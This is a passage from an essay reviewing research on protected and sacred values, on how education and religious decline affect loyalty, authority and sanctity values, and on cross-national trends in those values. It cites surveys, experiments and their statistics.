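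A later experiment with 63 people had a stronger effect. Some participants had to look for counterexamples to half of the acts. The share of protected answers fell from 48 to 34 percent for those acts and went from 46 to 47 percent for the others. Looking for counterexamples evidently did not change how people treated values they had not been asked to question.

The kind of counterexample also matters. Participants who had to look for counterexamples had given 51 protected answers, and they found exceptions to about two-thirds of them. In 20 cases they accepted a loss to prevent more of the same loss, such as some deaths to prevent more deaths. In only nine did they name a different good. Someone who would sacrifice one forest to save ten has accepted that saving some forests can mean losing another, but has not agreed to trade a forest for a different good.

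Small risks are a harder test. If a loss is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too:

*p* × ∞ = ∞ for every probability *p* above zero

Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether a regulator should approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as wiping out a wild plant. In cases where people said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even then, they still approved it 43 percent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. Approval fell to 7.5 percent when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

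Participants might have rounded a tiny probability down to zero. But in another experiment, people with protected values were also more willing to allow one instance of a harm than 125, and the number mattered about as much to them as to everyone else. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held."

These results are a serious problem for anyone who claims that a forest has infinite value, but less of a problem for someone who follows a rule about actions, as Baron and Spranca suggest most people do. A rule against destroying a species can forbid acts that will certainly destroy one without covering acts that carry a 1 in 10 million risk. People who follow such a rule still have to decide how large a risk breaks it, and any threshold will look arbitrary. Small risks also add up, so a regulator who approves 1,000 crops, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of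 wiping out a different plant species, should expect to lose about one species.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a related point about models of moral judgment. Researchers can treat a person's refusal to trade as a veto that belongs to her values, or as a quirk in how she answers questions. Treating it as a quirk assumes that the refusal is not part of her fundamental commitments, which is the point in dispute.

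### Peace deals with money attached

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people who, unlike Baron and Leshner's participants, had a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed certain compromises, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return to their former homes. Some rejected these compromises however much their people would gain. This group, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees.

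Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic deal required Israel to give up 99 percent of the West Bank and created a Palestinian state. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians also gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The basic deal already said that Israel would not take in any refugees, so this concession had almost no practical benefit for the settlers.

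The material offer reduced anger and support for violent opposition among non-absolutists but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, cutting the odds of intense support for violence among settlers to about a quarter and roughly halving the odds of intense anger and disgust among Palestinian students. The concessions did not make participants noticeably more confident that a deal would succeed, so a better expected outcome doesn't explain the change.

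The researchers assigned the deals at random, but not who held a value sacred, so absolutists may also have trusted the other side less and therefore seen money as a bribe. In two of the six experiments, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of violence. Most people hold human life sacred, so this looks more like a tragic trade-off than a taboo one, yet the offer hardened absolutists too. Perhaps they reacted to the attempt to buy their consent, whatever the payment.

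The same group has found similar results elsewhere. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), the anthropologist Scott Atran says that material offers could backfire in studies that also included Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. This happened even with values that had no religious basis at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent account of this research, warns that programs to buy off violent extremists could backfire for the same reason.

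Brain-imaging studies offer some indirect support. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, describes two studies in which people said how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Some areas at the front of the brain were less active when the value was sacred, which is consistent with less weighing of costs and benefits. But the researchers had chosen participants for their extreme views, and activity in a brain region is weak evidence about what someone is thinking.

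A 2025 survey gives a more hopeful picture of material benefits. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible peace deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement and the release of prisoners. This is consistent with Ginges and colleagues' findings, because a majority can welcome a deal that enrages absolutists. The popular deals also tended to include access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people, so they satisfied some sacred claims too.

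### Whether only binding values are at risk

Explicit trade-offs threaten care and fairness as well as binding values. Robert's critics were defending a child's life. In other experiments by Tetlock and colleagues, strong supporters of racial equality were angriest at people who used racial statistics, for example to charge poor Black neighborhoods more for insurance. Christian fundamentalists were just as defensive about authority and sanctity when they read that Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. People with very different sacred values all defended them with outrage and moral cleansing.

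The evidence that protected values weaken under questioning is also mostly about harm and rights. Baron and Leshner's examples included child labor, racial discrimination, lead water pipes and refusing cancer surgery to people who cannot pay. A few, such as the decay of original national documents, are close to loyalty concerns. None was clearly about obedience or chastity, so these experiments cannot show that binding values weaken more easily than values about harm and rights.

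Bartels (2008) found a similar effect for rules against harm. When people judged a harmful decision by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they judged both options side by side, their approval depended on the total harm and no longer on whether someone caused the harm or merely allowed it. Comparison can therefore weaken an absolute rule against harming people. In the market-mindset experiments, calculation also seemed to make care and fairness less important to people who aren't liberals.

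Explicit trade-offs threaten different values in different people, depending on what they hold sacred. Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020), in *Omission and Compromise*, asked 224 Italians how willing they would be to neglect various moral norms for money. People on the left and in the center were less willing to neglect norms of care or fairness than norms based on binding values. People on the left were also more willing than others to compromise on binding values. The sample was not representative, but the results suggest that cost-benefit reasoning would mostly challenge care and fairness in people on the left, because those are the values they protect.

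Selective weakening could still begin after a value has lost its absolute status. Suppose a city plans a road that would probably cause two traffic deaths and cut through an old cemetery, and the planners no longer treat either life or the cemetery as untouchable. They will certainly count the deaths, because preventing harm is one of the main purposes of the analysis. But they may count the cemetery only as the amount residents would pay to keep it, or leave it out. Concerns about care would no longer be enough to rule out the road but would still weigh heavily in the decision, while concerns about sanctity might carry little weight or none.

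This reflects which costs the planners record, not what reasoning does to sanctity. They could ask residents how many extra minutes they would drive to leave the graves alone, and give the answer a large weight. To find out whether trade-offs weaken some values more than others, researchers would need to ask the same people about equally cherished values of each kind, challenge each value equally hard, and measure how much weight it keeps.

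### An incoherent claim or a useful commitment

Baron and Leshner think that people often drop protected values because the values were confused. Someone who puts infinite value on human life could never cross a street to collect a large check, since a car might kill her. If she also puts infinite value on a forest, she has no way to choose between them. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues likewise doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. On this reading, someone who drops a protected value after a few good questions is correcting a mistake. She can still care a great deal about forests without claiming that she would give up everything else for one.

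In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) defend the refusal to compare some values. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argues that weighing a marriage against a pay rise is "impoverishing." They call two values constitutively incommensurable when people believe that weighing one against the other undermines it. If a man works out that he would betray his best friend for $3 million but not for $2 million, his friend would reasonably feel that something had already changed between them, even though the price is high and the man may never get such an offer.

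Fiske and Tetlock explain this through four ways of organizing relationships: sharing freely within a group, deferring to those of higher rank, keeping things even between equals, and trading at a price. A son who asks his mother for the bill after a holiday dinner insults her because he treats sharing as trade. Paying a judge for a verdict puts a price on authority, and buying a vote puts a price on equality. The theory therefore predicts that pricing also damages relationships built on care and fairness, so this damage would not be specific to the binding values either.

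It is less clear how making a comparison affects the person who makes it. Tetlock and colleagues used the phrase "to compare is to destroy," but they measured outrage at other people and willingness to volunteer. Most of their participants defended the value more strongly after thinking about a taboo trade-off, and so did the absolutists who received material offers. But protected values weakened when Baron and Leshner asked people to find their own exceptions. The effect may therefore depend on who makes the comparison. People can resist whoever offers them a bribe, but they have nobody to be angry with when they think of a counterexample themselves.

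The commitment may also have practical uses. If people know that an official won't accept a bribe of any size, they have less reason to keep raising their offers. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports another possible benefit, which is that people with strong protected values, who refused to make trade-offs, did better on one test of rationality. In choices about the environment, they decided the same way whether outcomes were described as gains or as losses, while people with few protected values were easily swayed by the wording.

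Refusing to weigh a sacred value against other goods can be useful, but it can also hide a trade that people are already making. Fiske and Tetlock describe a lawyer whose boss wants him to work past midnight on an evening he promised to his wife. He has divided his time between his job and his marriage for years, following a routine that let him and his wife avoid discussing the trade. Hospitals and governments ration care in much the same way, and Fiske and Tetlock observe that officials delay, blame others or obscure what they have done. Patients who lose out under a hidden rule cannot object to it, which is a good reason to make such choices explicit even if that offends people.

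The two readings fit different cases. Someone who says a forest is worth more than any number of human lives has probably not thought about what that implies, and reflection corrects her error. The friend who refuses to work out his price need not believe anything false, since he can know that he might give in to some offer and still think it disloyal to calculate it. He would need a reason to prefer the calculation to the friendship as it was.

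People can also come to price things without any such reflection. Fiske and Tetlock describe how the French colonizers' habit of charging for work and food shocked the Moose of Burkina Faso, who told a story that French parents gave their grown children an itemized bill for raising them. Many colonial governments in Africa imposed flat taxes payable only in money, which forced people to work for wages or sell crops. A villager might have begun to think about labor in terms of its price because he had a tax to pay, whether or not he had ever questioned the older custom of helping a neighbor for free.

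## What education changes

People can also come to care less about obedience or chastity after years of education. Suppose Ruth grows up in a devout farming family, studies sociology in a city, and at thirty no longer believes that adults should obey their parents. She may have learned to test arguments at university and then tested that belief. Her lecturers may have taught her that parental authority supports unfair arrangements. She may have absorbed the views of her friends and tutors. Or she may have gone to university because she already had doubts.

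Of the ways education might change loyalty, authority and sanctity values, training in reasoning is the closest to reflection. Course content may or may not involve reflection, because a lecture can give a student an argument to weigh or an approved answer to repeat. If graduates already doubted these values before they enrolled, education didn't change their values, and the difference between them and other people is a selection effect.

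### American students from similar backgrounds

*College and the "Culture War"* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) used a survey that interviewed 3,370 American teenagers in 2002 and 2003 and followed them until they were 23 to 29. In the last round, participants answered a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Broćić and Miles compared 2,012 of them, adjusting for teenage characteristics, including school grades, religiosity, views on premarital sex and parents' politics.

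| Field of study | Binding values, bachelor's | Binding values, graduate study | Moral relativism, bachelor's | Moral relativism, graduate study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities, arts and social sciences | −.34 | −.42 | −.19 | −.24 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | −.21 | −.29 | −.20 | −.24 |
| Business and agriculture | −.01 | −.08 | −.14 | −.18 |
| School teaching | .20 | .13 | −.18 | −.22 |

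The figures are differences from people who never went to college, in standard deviations. For binding values, only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The sample included only 58 people who studied school teaching, so their figures are very uncertain.

The humanities figures are large for this subject. Evangelical teenagers who were also one standard deviation more religious later scored .38 higher on binding values than non-religious teenagers, so a humanities degree offsets most of that difference. Education had no detectable effect on care and fairness.

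The main weakness is that the survey measured binding values only once, after most people had finished studying. If Ruth had doubts at fifteen that the questions about religion and sex missed, they would be counted as an effect of college. Broćić and Miles could check for this problem in the case of moral relativism, which was measured three times, and they found little sign that fixed differences between people distorted the results. But doubts about chastity may influence who studies sociology more than views about relativism do.

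### Following people and comparing siblings

Researchers can remove many selection effects by comparing each person with his or her earlier self. Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal?*, did this with the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. The study measured authoritarianism, meaning support for social order over individual liberty, at four ages between 16 and 42. One typical statement was that lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences. Scott's simpler model is:

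*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β*x*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is person *i*'s score at age *t*, and αᵢ is that person's baseline, which accounts for anything that stays constant, such as upbringing. γₜ covers changes everyone goes through at that age. *x*ᵢₜ is 1 once the person has a degree and 0 before, so β is the change that comes with graduating, and εᵢₜ is whatever is left over.

Scott found that graduating made people less authoritarian and less racially prejudiced. Scott ran the analysis on 1,520 people with complete answers and again on 15,874 people after estimating the missing answers. On an LSE blog, Scott concludes that graduates differ from others partly because of university itself and partly because of who goes.

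The model assumes that, without a degree, graduates would have changed in the same way as everyone else. This assumption would be wrong if, say, ambitious people drift away from their parents' views in their twenties wherever they live. A second model partly deals with this by adjusting for reading and mathematics ability at ten, parents' class and education, and the mother's own authoritarianism. The authoritarianism scale is also incomplete, because it comes close to measuring authority but omits the other binding values, loyalty and sanctity.

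Siblings offer another comparison because they share parents and usually a home. Scott describes an American study of sibling pairs in which only one had graduated. The graduates supported civil liberties and gender equality more than their siblings did, although family background explained the difference in general political orientation. Siblings can still differ in ability and temperament. Comparing identical twins would remove more of these differences, but researchers would still need to know why only one twin went to university.

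Unlike some studies that follow people over time, Lancee and Sarrasin (2015) found that attitudes to immigration barely changed as people in a Swiss panel passed through education. But only 7 percent of the cases involved university, so Scott thinks the study may have been too small to rule out an effect of university.

### When the law keeps pupils in school

Governments sometimes raise the school-leaving age. Pupils born just after the cut-off date have to stay in school longer than those born just before it, although the two groups are otherwise much alike. Pupils don't choose their birth dates, so selection can't easily explain a difference in the groups' later attitudes.

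Scott reviews several studies of this kind. Cavaille and Marshall (2019) found that extra schooling reduced hostility to immigration. Nunziata and d'Hombres (2016) found the same across more European countries, and also found that schooling made attitudes to sexuality more liberal. But in Norway, Finseraas and colleagues (2018) found no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

An extra compulsory year typically adds only about four months of actual schooling, because many pupils would have stayed anyway. To estimate the effect of a full year, researchers divide:

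effect of one year = difference in attitudes ÷ difference in years of schooling

If the two groups differ by 0.03 standard deviations, the estimate is 0.03 ÷ (4/12) = 0.09. The division also triples any error in the original difference. The result applies to pupils who would otherwise have left early, and they may react differently from those who go on to university.

These studies provide good evidence that schooling can change some attitudes, but they don't show how. A sixteen-year-old who has to stay in school gets more mathematics, more civics and more time with teachers and classmates, and any of these could be the cause. Attitudes to immigrants and sexuality are also only indirect measures of loyalty and sanctity.

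### Intelligence matters more among people who went to college

If reasoning weakens binding values, clever children should move away from tradition as they grow up. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, by Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale (2008), reported that among 7,070 members of the 1970 British cohort, those who scored higher on intelligence tests at ten held more liberal and anti-traditional attitudes at thirty. Educational qualifications explained part of the link. The measure of attitudes was broad, covering racism, working mothers and trust in democratic politics, so it is only loosely comparable with the binding values.

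A link across a whole cohort could arise even if intelligence mattered only among people who went to university. Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Minnesota families in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*. According to Petrova, they gave 2,769 young people a questionnaire about traditional values at ages 17, 24 and 29. It covered obscenity, religious authority and strict parental discipline, which are close to authority and sanctity.

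At 17, intelligence was unrelated to traditional values, and teenagers who later enrolled at a four-year university were slightly more traditional than the rest. Over the next twelve years, people who never went to college became slightly more traditional, regardless of intelligence. People who went to college became less traditional, and the most intelligent of them changed the most. The pattern was strongest among those who went on to graduate or professional school.

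A simple equation captures the result:

change in traditional values = *a* + *b* × intelligence + *c* × college + *d* × (intelligence × college)

For people who did not attend college, the last two terms are zero, so *b* alone measures any effect of intelligence, and it was about zero. For people who did attend, *d* was negative, so higher intelligence meant a larger fall.

This is a serious problem for the idea that intelligence alone leads people to reject traditional values. An intelligent electrician who didn't go to college has twelve years to question why she should defer to a priest, yet she is apparently no more likely to stop than a less intelligent colleague. Something about college, or about the lives of people who go there, seems to be necessary for the change.

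Teenage rebellion could be hiding a link between intelligence and untraditional views in the result at 17. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness*, which covers 3,330 people of that age, points out that teenagers who reject traditional attitudes often also break rules in delinquent ways, and that delinquency goes with lower intelligence. A hidden link at 17 would not by itself explain why intelligence failed to predict later change among people who didn't go to college.

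One other possible explanation is that people who skip college often marry and have children earlier, which may make them more traditional. The sample was also mostly white and from one region. But 3,291 of the parents showed a similar pattern. Higher intelligence predicted less traditional values strongly in those who had attended college but only weakly in those who had stopped after high school.

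Isen and colleagues suggest that intelligent students are better at absorbing what professors teach. They doubt that friends were the main influence, because intelligent people tend to resist peer pressure and would have changed least if friends were driving the change. This argument is weak if intelligent students also choose different friends. The researchers also consider that intelligent students may be quicker to notice which views carry prestige and adjust what they say.

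### What students learn and from whom

Comparing fields of study should help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of course content. A physics degree involves a lot of careful reasoning but little teaching about the family. Physics students should therefore keep their binding values if only content matters, but lose as much as sociology students if only reasoning matters. In the American data, science graduates fell in between. Business graduates hardly differed from people who never went to college, though they too had classmates, a campus and some training in analysis.

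Simon, Devine and Furlong (2025), in *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?*, followed students in the British Election Study's internet panel and found a subtle shift towards liberal views. In contrast to the American results, the shift in social attitudes was larger among students of science and other subjects outside the humanities and social sciences. Perhaps humanities students were already liberal when they arrived, so their views had less room to become more so. If so, part of the large American figure for the humanities may reflect who chose those subjects.

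Simon and colleagues also found that students who moved away from home or attended a single-campus university changed more than others, but only in their economic attitudes. If close contact with other students were the main reason for liberal social attitudes, these students' social attitudes should have changed more too.

Tests of moral reasoning are another way to examine the reasoning route. In the Defining Issues Test, people read moral dilemmas and say which considerations matter most. They score higher if they favor principles open to scrutiny over self-interest or existing rules. Broćić and Miles cite evidence that higher education moves students toward this kind of reasoning. Sanctity scores are closely tied to religion, so if such reasoning also undermined sanctity, people who score high on the Defining Issues Test should be less religious.

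Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, found that moral reasoning was unrelated to religiosity across 15 studies with 3,441 people (effect size 0.00) and barely related to political orientation (−0.07). It was more closely related to academic ability (0.24), and some critics think the test used to measure moral reasoning mostly measures verbal skill. The result for religion is surprising because the test grew out of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which Haidt criticizes for treating morality as justice and disparaging authority and tradition. If he is right, religious people should have scored lower.

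### More certainty, but not more care

Students in nearly every field became less likely to agree that there are no definite rights and wrongs for everybody. This fall in moral relativism fits poorly with one version of the reasoning account, in which students meet many cultures, notice that each has its own rules, and conclude that none of the rules is binding. Humanities students were also more likely to think that people should adjust their moral views as the world changes. So Ruth may come to think that her parents' views are outdated and that her own are simply correct.

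Broćić and Miles suspect that universities teach some moral views as settled, and that students treat them as expert knowledge. This is plausible, but the loss of relativism doesn't show that students were indoctrinated, because careful reasoning could also make someone less relativist. A student who asks herself whether slavery was right for the societies that practiced it may decide that some things are wrong everywhere.

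Education doesn't reliably strengthen fairness either. In the British cohort, graduating made people more right-wing on economic questions, which include views on inequality. Scott cites Gelepithis and Giani, who argue that university teaches inclusion but weakens solidarity. Mendelberg and colleagues (2017) found that American students at colleges with many affluent classmates became more right-wing on economics, probably because they adopted their classmates' norms. A graduate may therefore object more to racial discrimination and less to low taxes on the rich, and their average fairness score could stay the same.

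### School systems outside the West

Mathematics and logic are much the same everywhere, so if learning them weakened binding values, education should have similar effects in very different countries. There is little good evidence on this because the studies that deal best with selection come from Europe and the United States. According to Scott, Drazanová (2017) analysed the World and European Values Surveys and found that more educated people were generally more tolerant, but that the strength of the link depended on a country's liberal-democratic tradition. This fits the idea that schools pass on the norms of the society that runs them.

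It is weak evidence against the reasoning route, though. Schools in less democratic countries may discourage pupils from questioning what they are told, so their pupils could be getting less practice in reasoning as well as different content. People can also tolerate other groups and still be strongly loyal to their own.

Yilmaz and Alper found no link between analytic thinking and binding values in non-WEIRD countries. Researchers could learn more by following pupils in a school system that trains reasoning intensively and also teaches respect for parents and the nation. If those pupils still came to value authority less, it would be much more convincing that reasoning was the cause.

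### How much of the change reasoning can explain

No study has directly measured how much of education's effect comes from reasoning, but the American figures allow a rough estimate. If science degrees weaken binding values only by training people to reason, and humanities degrees provide the same training, reasoning would account for .21 of the .34 standard deviation drop among humanities graduates, or about 60 percent.

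That share is probably too high. Science students also meet liberal professors and friends, and selection may account for part of both figures. Business graduates presumably learned to reason too, yet their binding values barely differed from those of people who never went to college. The share could be higher only if something else about science or business degrees strengthens binding values and hides the effect of reasoning, which is possible but has no direct support.

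The Minnesota results suggest that reasoning ability matters mainly in combination with what college provides. An intelligent student may follow an argument against parental authority that a weaker student misses, and change her mind as a result. Or she may be better at working out what her professor wants to read. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning students to courses that either defend or criticize traditional authority, with equally strong arguments and equally respected teachers. If the most intelligent students moved towards whichever view their course favored, their intelligence would be helping them learn the view favored around them. If they moved away from authority in both courses, reasoning would explain much more of the change.

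## Religious decline and long-run trends in values

A child can grow up caring less about obedience or chastity than her grandparents did without going to university or arguing with anyone. Suppose Marta's grandmother fasted every Friday and walked four miles to Mass. Marta's mother taught her the same prayers but took her to church only at Christmas. Marta has heard that people should honor their elders and keep holy days, but she has never seen anyone give up anything to do so. At twenty she doesn't object to these ideas, but she rarely thinks about them.

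The grandmother's fasting and walking are what psychologists call credibility-enhancing displays, acts that would be wasted effort for someone who didn't believe. Children cannot check whether God exists, so they take belief more seriously when adults make sacrifices for it. Ståhl (2021) suggests in *The amoral atheist?* that many of these displays also teach binding values, because people who give money to a parish or chant together show that the community matters to them. If such displays became less common, faith and binding values could both weaken without either causing the other.

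Greater safety could have a similar effect. Religious belief is stronger in countries with more poverty and child deaths, and in experiments, reminding people of death strengthens both their faith and their preference for their own group. If fear strengthens people's attachment to God and to their group, people who grow up with good hospitals and pensions have less reason for either attachment.

### How religion lapses between generations

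Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, compared adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries. In very religious countries such as Senegal, younger people attended worship less often but considered religion just as important as older people did. In moderately religious countries, younger people were lower on attendance, importance and religious identification. In very secular countries such as Denmark, the age groups differed mostly in whether they identified with a religion.

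Stolz and colleagues infer that religion declines in a fixed order over about 200 years. People first stop attending services, later generations stop considering religion important, and still later ones stop calling themselves religious. On this account, children believe less because their parents teach a religion they no longer practice.

The order fits Marta's family, but it doesn't rule out reasoning. Her mother may have had doubts and given up the most demanding habit first. The evidence also comes mostly from comparing countries at different stages, since only 17 countries had enough surveys for the researchers to follow them over time. *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith, 2025) attributes most of the long American decline to younger generations replacing older ones, but every generation also became less religious as it aged, so upbringing doesn't explain all of the decline there.

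*Generational and Time Period Differences in American Adolescents' Religious Orientation, 1966–2014* reports that religion declined more among teenagers of lower socioeconomic status. If better schooling or more practice in argument were the main cause, the decline should have been larger among better-off teenagers, unless their families had already stopped practicing.

A country can become more or less religious without anyone changing their mind. Stolz and colleagues found that Israel does not fit their sequence of religious decline, partly because very religious Jews have more children than secular ones.

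### Unbelievers in the United States and Sweden

Ståhl ran two large online surveys, one in the United States, where most people believe in God, and one in Sweden, where many do not. He included only people who were definite that God does or does not exist. In both countries, unbelievers scored considerably lower than believers on binding values. The two groups hardly differed on care and fairness, where disbelief explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Because disbelief is common in Sweden, the results there suggest that American unbelievers don't score low merely because they tend to defy convention.

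Ståhl then asked whether disbelief itself predicts weak binding values or whether the two have the same causes. In both surveys, respondents reported how much religious sacrifice and worship they saw in their community while growing up. The first survey also measured how dangerous they think the world is. The second instead measured analytic cognitive style, using Cognitive Reflection Test problems, and mentalizing, the ability to understand what other people think and feel.

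| Share of variation in binding values explained by | First survey (2,131 people) | Second survey (2,062 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief, ignoring the background factors | .125 | .112 |
| The background factors together | .23 | .265 |
| Disbelief, once those factors are counted | .029 | .015 |

If losing faith was the step that weakened Marta's binding values, unbelievers should score lower on those values than believers with similar childhoods and ways of thinking. In the second survey they did, but only slightly. A .015 share of variance corresponds to a correlation of about .12, compared with about .33 for the original .112.

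The order in which Ståhl entered the factors does not by itself produce this result. In the second survey, disbelief and the three background factors together explain .265 + .015 = .280 of the variation. If disbelief had been entered first and credited with all the overlap, the background factors would still have added .280 − .112 = .168.

The .265 includes analytic style and mentalizing as well as upbringing, and Ståhl does not divide it between them. His other results suggest that upbringing matters more than analytic style. The first survey did not measure analytic style and still explained .23. In the second, where Americans scored higher than Swedes on binding values, the statistical path through childhood displays (.190) was about four times as large as the path through analytic style (.044). Displays also predicted belief in God more strongly than analytic style did. A person one standard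 deviation higher on childhood exposure had 2.8 times the odds of believing, while someone one standard deviation more analytic had about two-thirds the odds.

Part of that advantage may come from how Ståhl measured each factor. People rated both their childhood surroundings and their moral values on scales, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would score high on both. The reasoning problems have right answers, so they avoid this bias. Believers may also remember more religion from childhood than unbelievers who grew up in similar surroundings. And a village where everyone attends church probably teaches children to obey their parents in many other ways, which may account for the effect attributed to the displays.

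The scale for binding values also favored a religious explanation, because one of its items asked about what God would approve of. The second survey used only the relevance half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to save time, which doubled that item's weight from one in eighteen binding items to one in nine. But Ståhl found much the same when he analyzed each foundation separately, including loyalty, whose score doesn't include that item.

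The evidence on safety is weaker. People who saw the world as less dangerous were more often unbelievers and had weaker binding values, but the scale measures fear. Its statements include one about chaos erupting any day now. Anxious people in safe places can score higher than calm people in dangerous ones.

### Moral words in a century of books

If religious decline weakened binding values in general, writers might also have used fewer words about loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) tracked 304 moral words and word stems in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They expressed each word's yearly frequency as a percentage of its highest frequency, then averaged these percentages across the words for each moral foundation.

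| Words about | Trend from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Rose fairly steadily |
| Authority | Fell until about 1950, rose to a peak in the late 1960s, then fell steeply |
| Sanctity | Fell steeply until about 1980, then rose |
| Care | Fell gently until about 1960, then rose steeply from about 1980 |
| Fairness | No usable trend, because the words did not move together |

The three binding values followed different trends. Sanctity words declined most clearly, and even they recovered after 1980. Wheeler and colleagues speculate that the recovery is connected with the conservative politics of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher.

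Word counts measure what writers discuss, which may not be what they value. The peak in authority words came largely from words such as "disobey," "dissent" and "rebel," which many writers in the 1960s used with approval. The rise in loyalty words is similarly hard to interpret. It came from words such as "family," "group" and "nation" until about 1970, and from words such as "enemy," "foreign" and "terrorist" after the mid-1960s. The collection may also contain a growing share of scientific books, which often use "group" in senses unrelated to loyalty. The books are therefore poor evidence that loyalty values grew stronger, and not much better evidence that sanctity values grew weaker.

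### Obedience in Australia and Pakistan

People report their own values in surveys, though surveys don't go back as far. The World Values Survey has covered over 100 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to describe two main differences between societies. According to *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*, one runs from traditional values, including religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as equality and a say in decisions.

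Inglehart argued that as countries become richer and safer, people care less about obeying the group and more about expressing themselves. This applies the safety explanation to whole countries and implies that they should become more alike in their values as poorer ones get richer.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions. The seven questions with the most divergence included homosexuality, divorce, abortion and whether obedience is an important quality in children. Australians and Pakistanis gave fairly similar answers about obedience at first:

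| Called obedience an important quality in children | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistan | 32% | 49% |

Respondents can pick only a few qualities from a list, so fewer can end up picking obedience just because they have come to like another quality more. That could explain part of the fall in Australia, but it doesn't obviously explain the rise in Pakistan.

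Wealth had different effects in different regions. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from .49 to .74 in Canada but only from .29 to .44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values, but they found no such link in Asia or Africa.

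One possible defense of Inglehart is that values change slowly and newly rich countries need another generation or two. Jackson and Medvedev think it is also possible that wealth gives non-Western countries the confidence to affirm their own traditions. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, though the divergence has slowed, which fits the first. For now, the idea that prosperity weakens respect for authority fits Western countries much better than others, as the link with analytic thinking did.

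### Signs of a reversal since 2020

Religious decline has at least paused in the United States. According to Pew Research Center's *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (2026), 83 percent of adults identified with a religion in 2007, 71 percent in 2020 and 70 percent in 2026. The share of adults who pray daily fell from 58 to 48 percent and has since stayed at about that level.

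The youngest adults have attracted the most attention. Among those now aged about 18 to 22, 41 percent attend services at least monthly, compared with 27 percent of people a few years older. Christian Today's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* reports from the same research that attendance is especially high among young men (47 percent) and young Republicans (55 percent). If children learn binding values by watching what adults do, attendance matters more than private belief, which they cannot see.

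But the estimate for the youngest adults comes from only 443 people, and they pray less than older adults do. Smith also describes an earlier similarity between age groups that didn't last. In 2007, 52 percent of the youngest adults attended monthly, about the same as the next older group, but their attendance fell faster over the following seven years. Many people of that age still live at home and may go to church with their parents.

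The evidence for a revival in Britain was weaker. Tremlett, in *The Resurgence That Never Was*, recounts how the Bible Society reported a sharp rise in churchgoing among young people between 2018 and 2024. According to the research institute NatCen, YouGov, which had run the poll, later said that fraudulent responses had made it unreliable. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that in the institute's own long-running survey, churchgoing among people aged 18 to 34 went from 5 percent in 2017 to 4 percent in 2025. Among people over 70 it fell from 18 to 9 percent, so congregations may look younger because older members have left.

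These surveys measured religion, not binding values. If Ståhl is right about childhood, a change in attendance today would affect adults' values only after today's children grow up. Newer international data on values will also take time. The World Values Survey planned its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began fieldwork in its first country in December 2025.

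Trust in institutions has fallen sharply worldwide, especially among younger people and in poorer countries, according to an early result reported in the abstract of a talk in the World Values Survey's *WVS Webinar on April 08. Trust in a Changing World* (2026). This need not mean that people value authority less, since someone who believes citizens should obey their leaders may be the angriest when those leaders take bribes.

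### Whether loyalty and sanctity move to new objects

People who leave religion might keep their binding values and attach them to a nation, a party, nature or the body. Many surveys would miss this. Someone who comes to revere an ancient forest instead of God will score lower on questions about God and chastity, and few questionnaires ask about reverence for nature. *Cultural values and digital gap* describes the traditional side of Inglehart and Welzel's map as a combination of religion, family, homeland and parenthood, so someone who replaces church with fervent nationalism could stay in the same place on the map.

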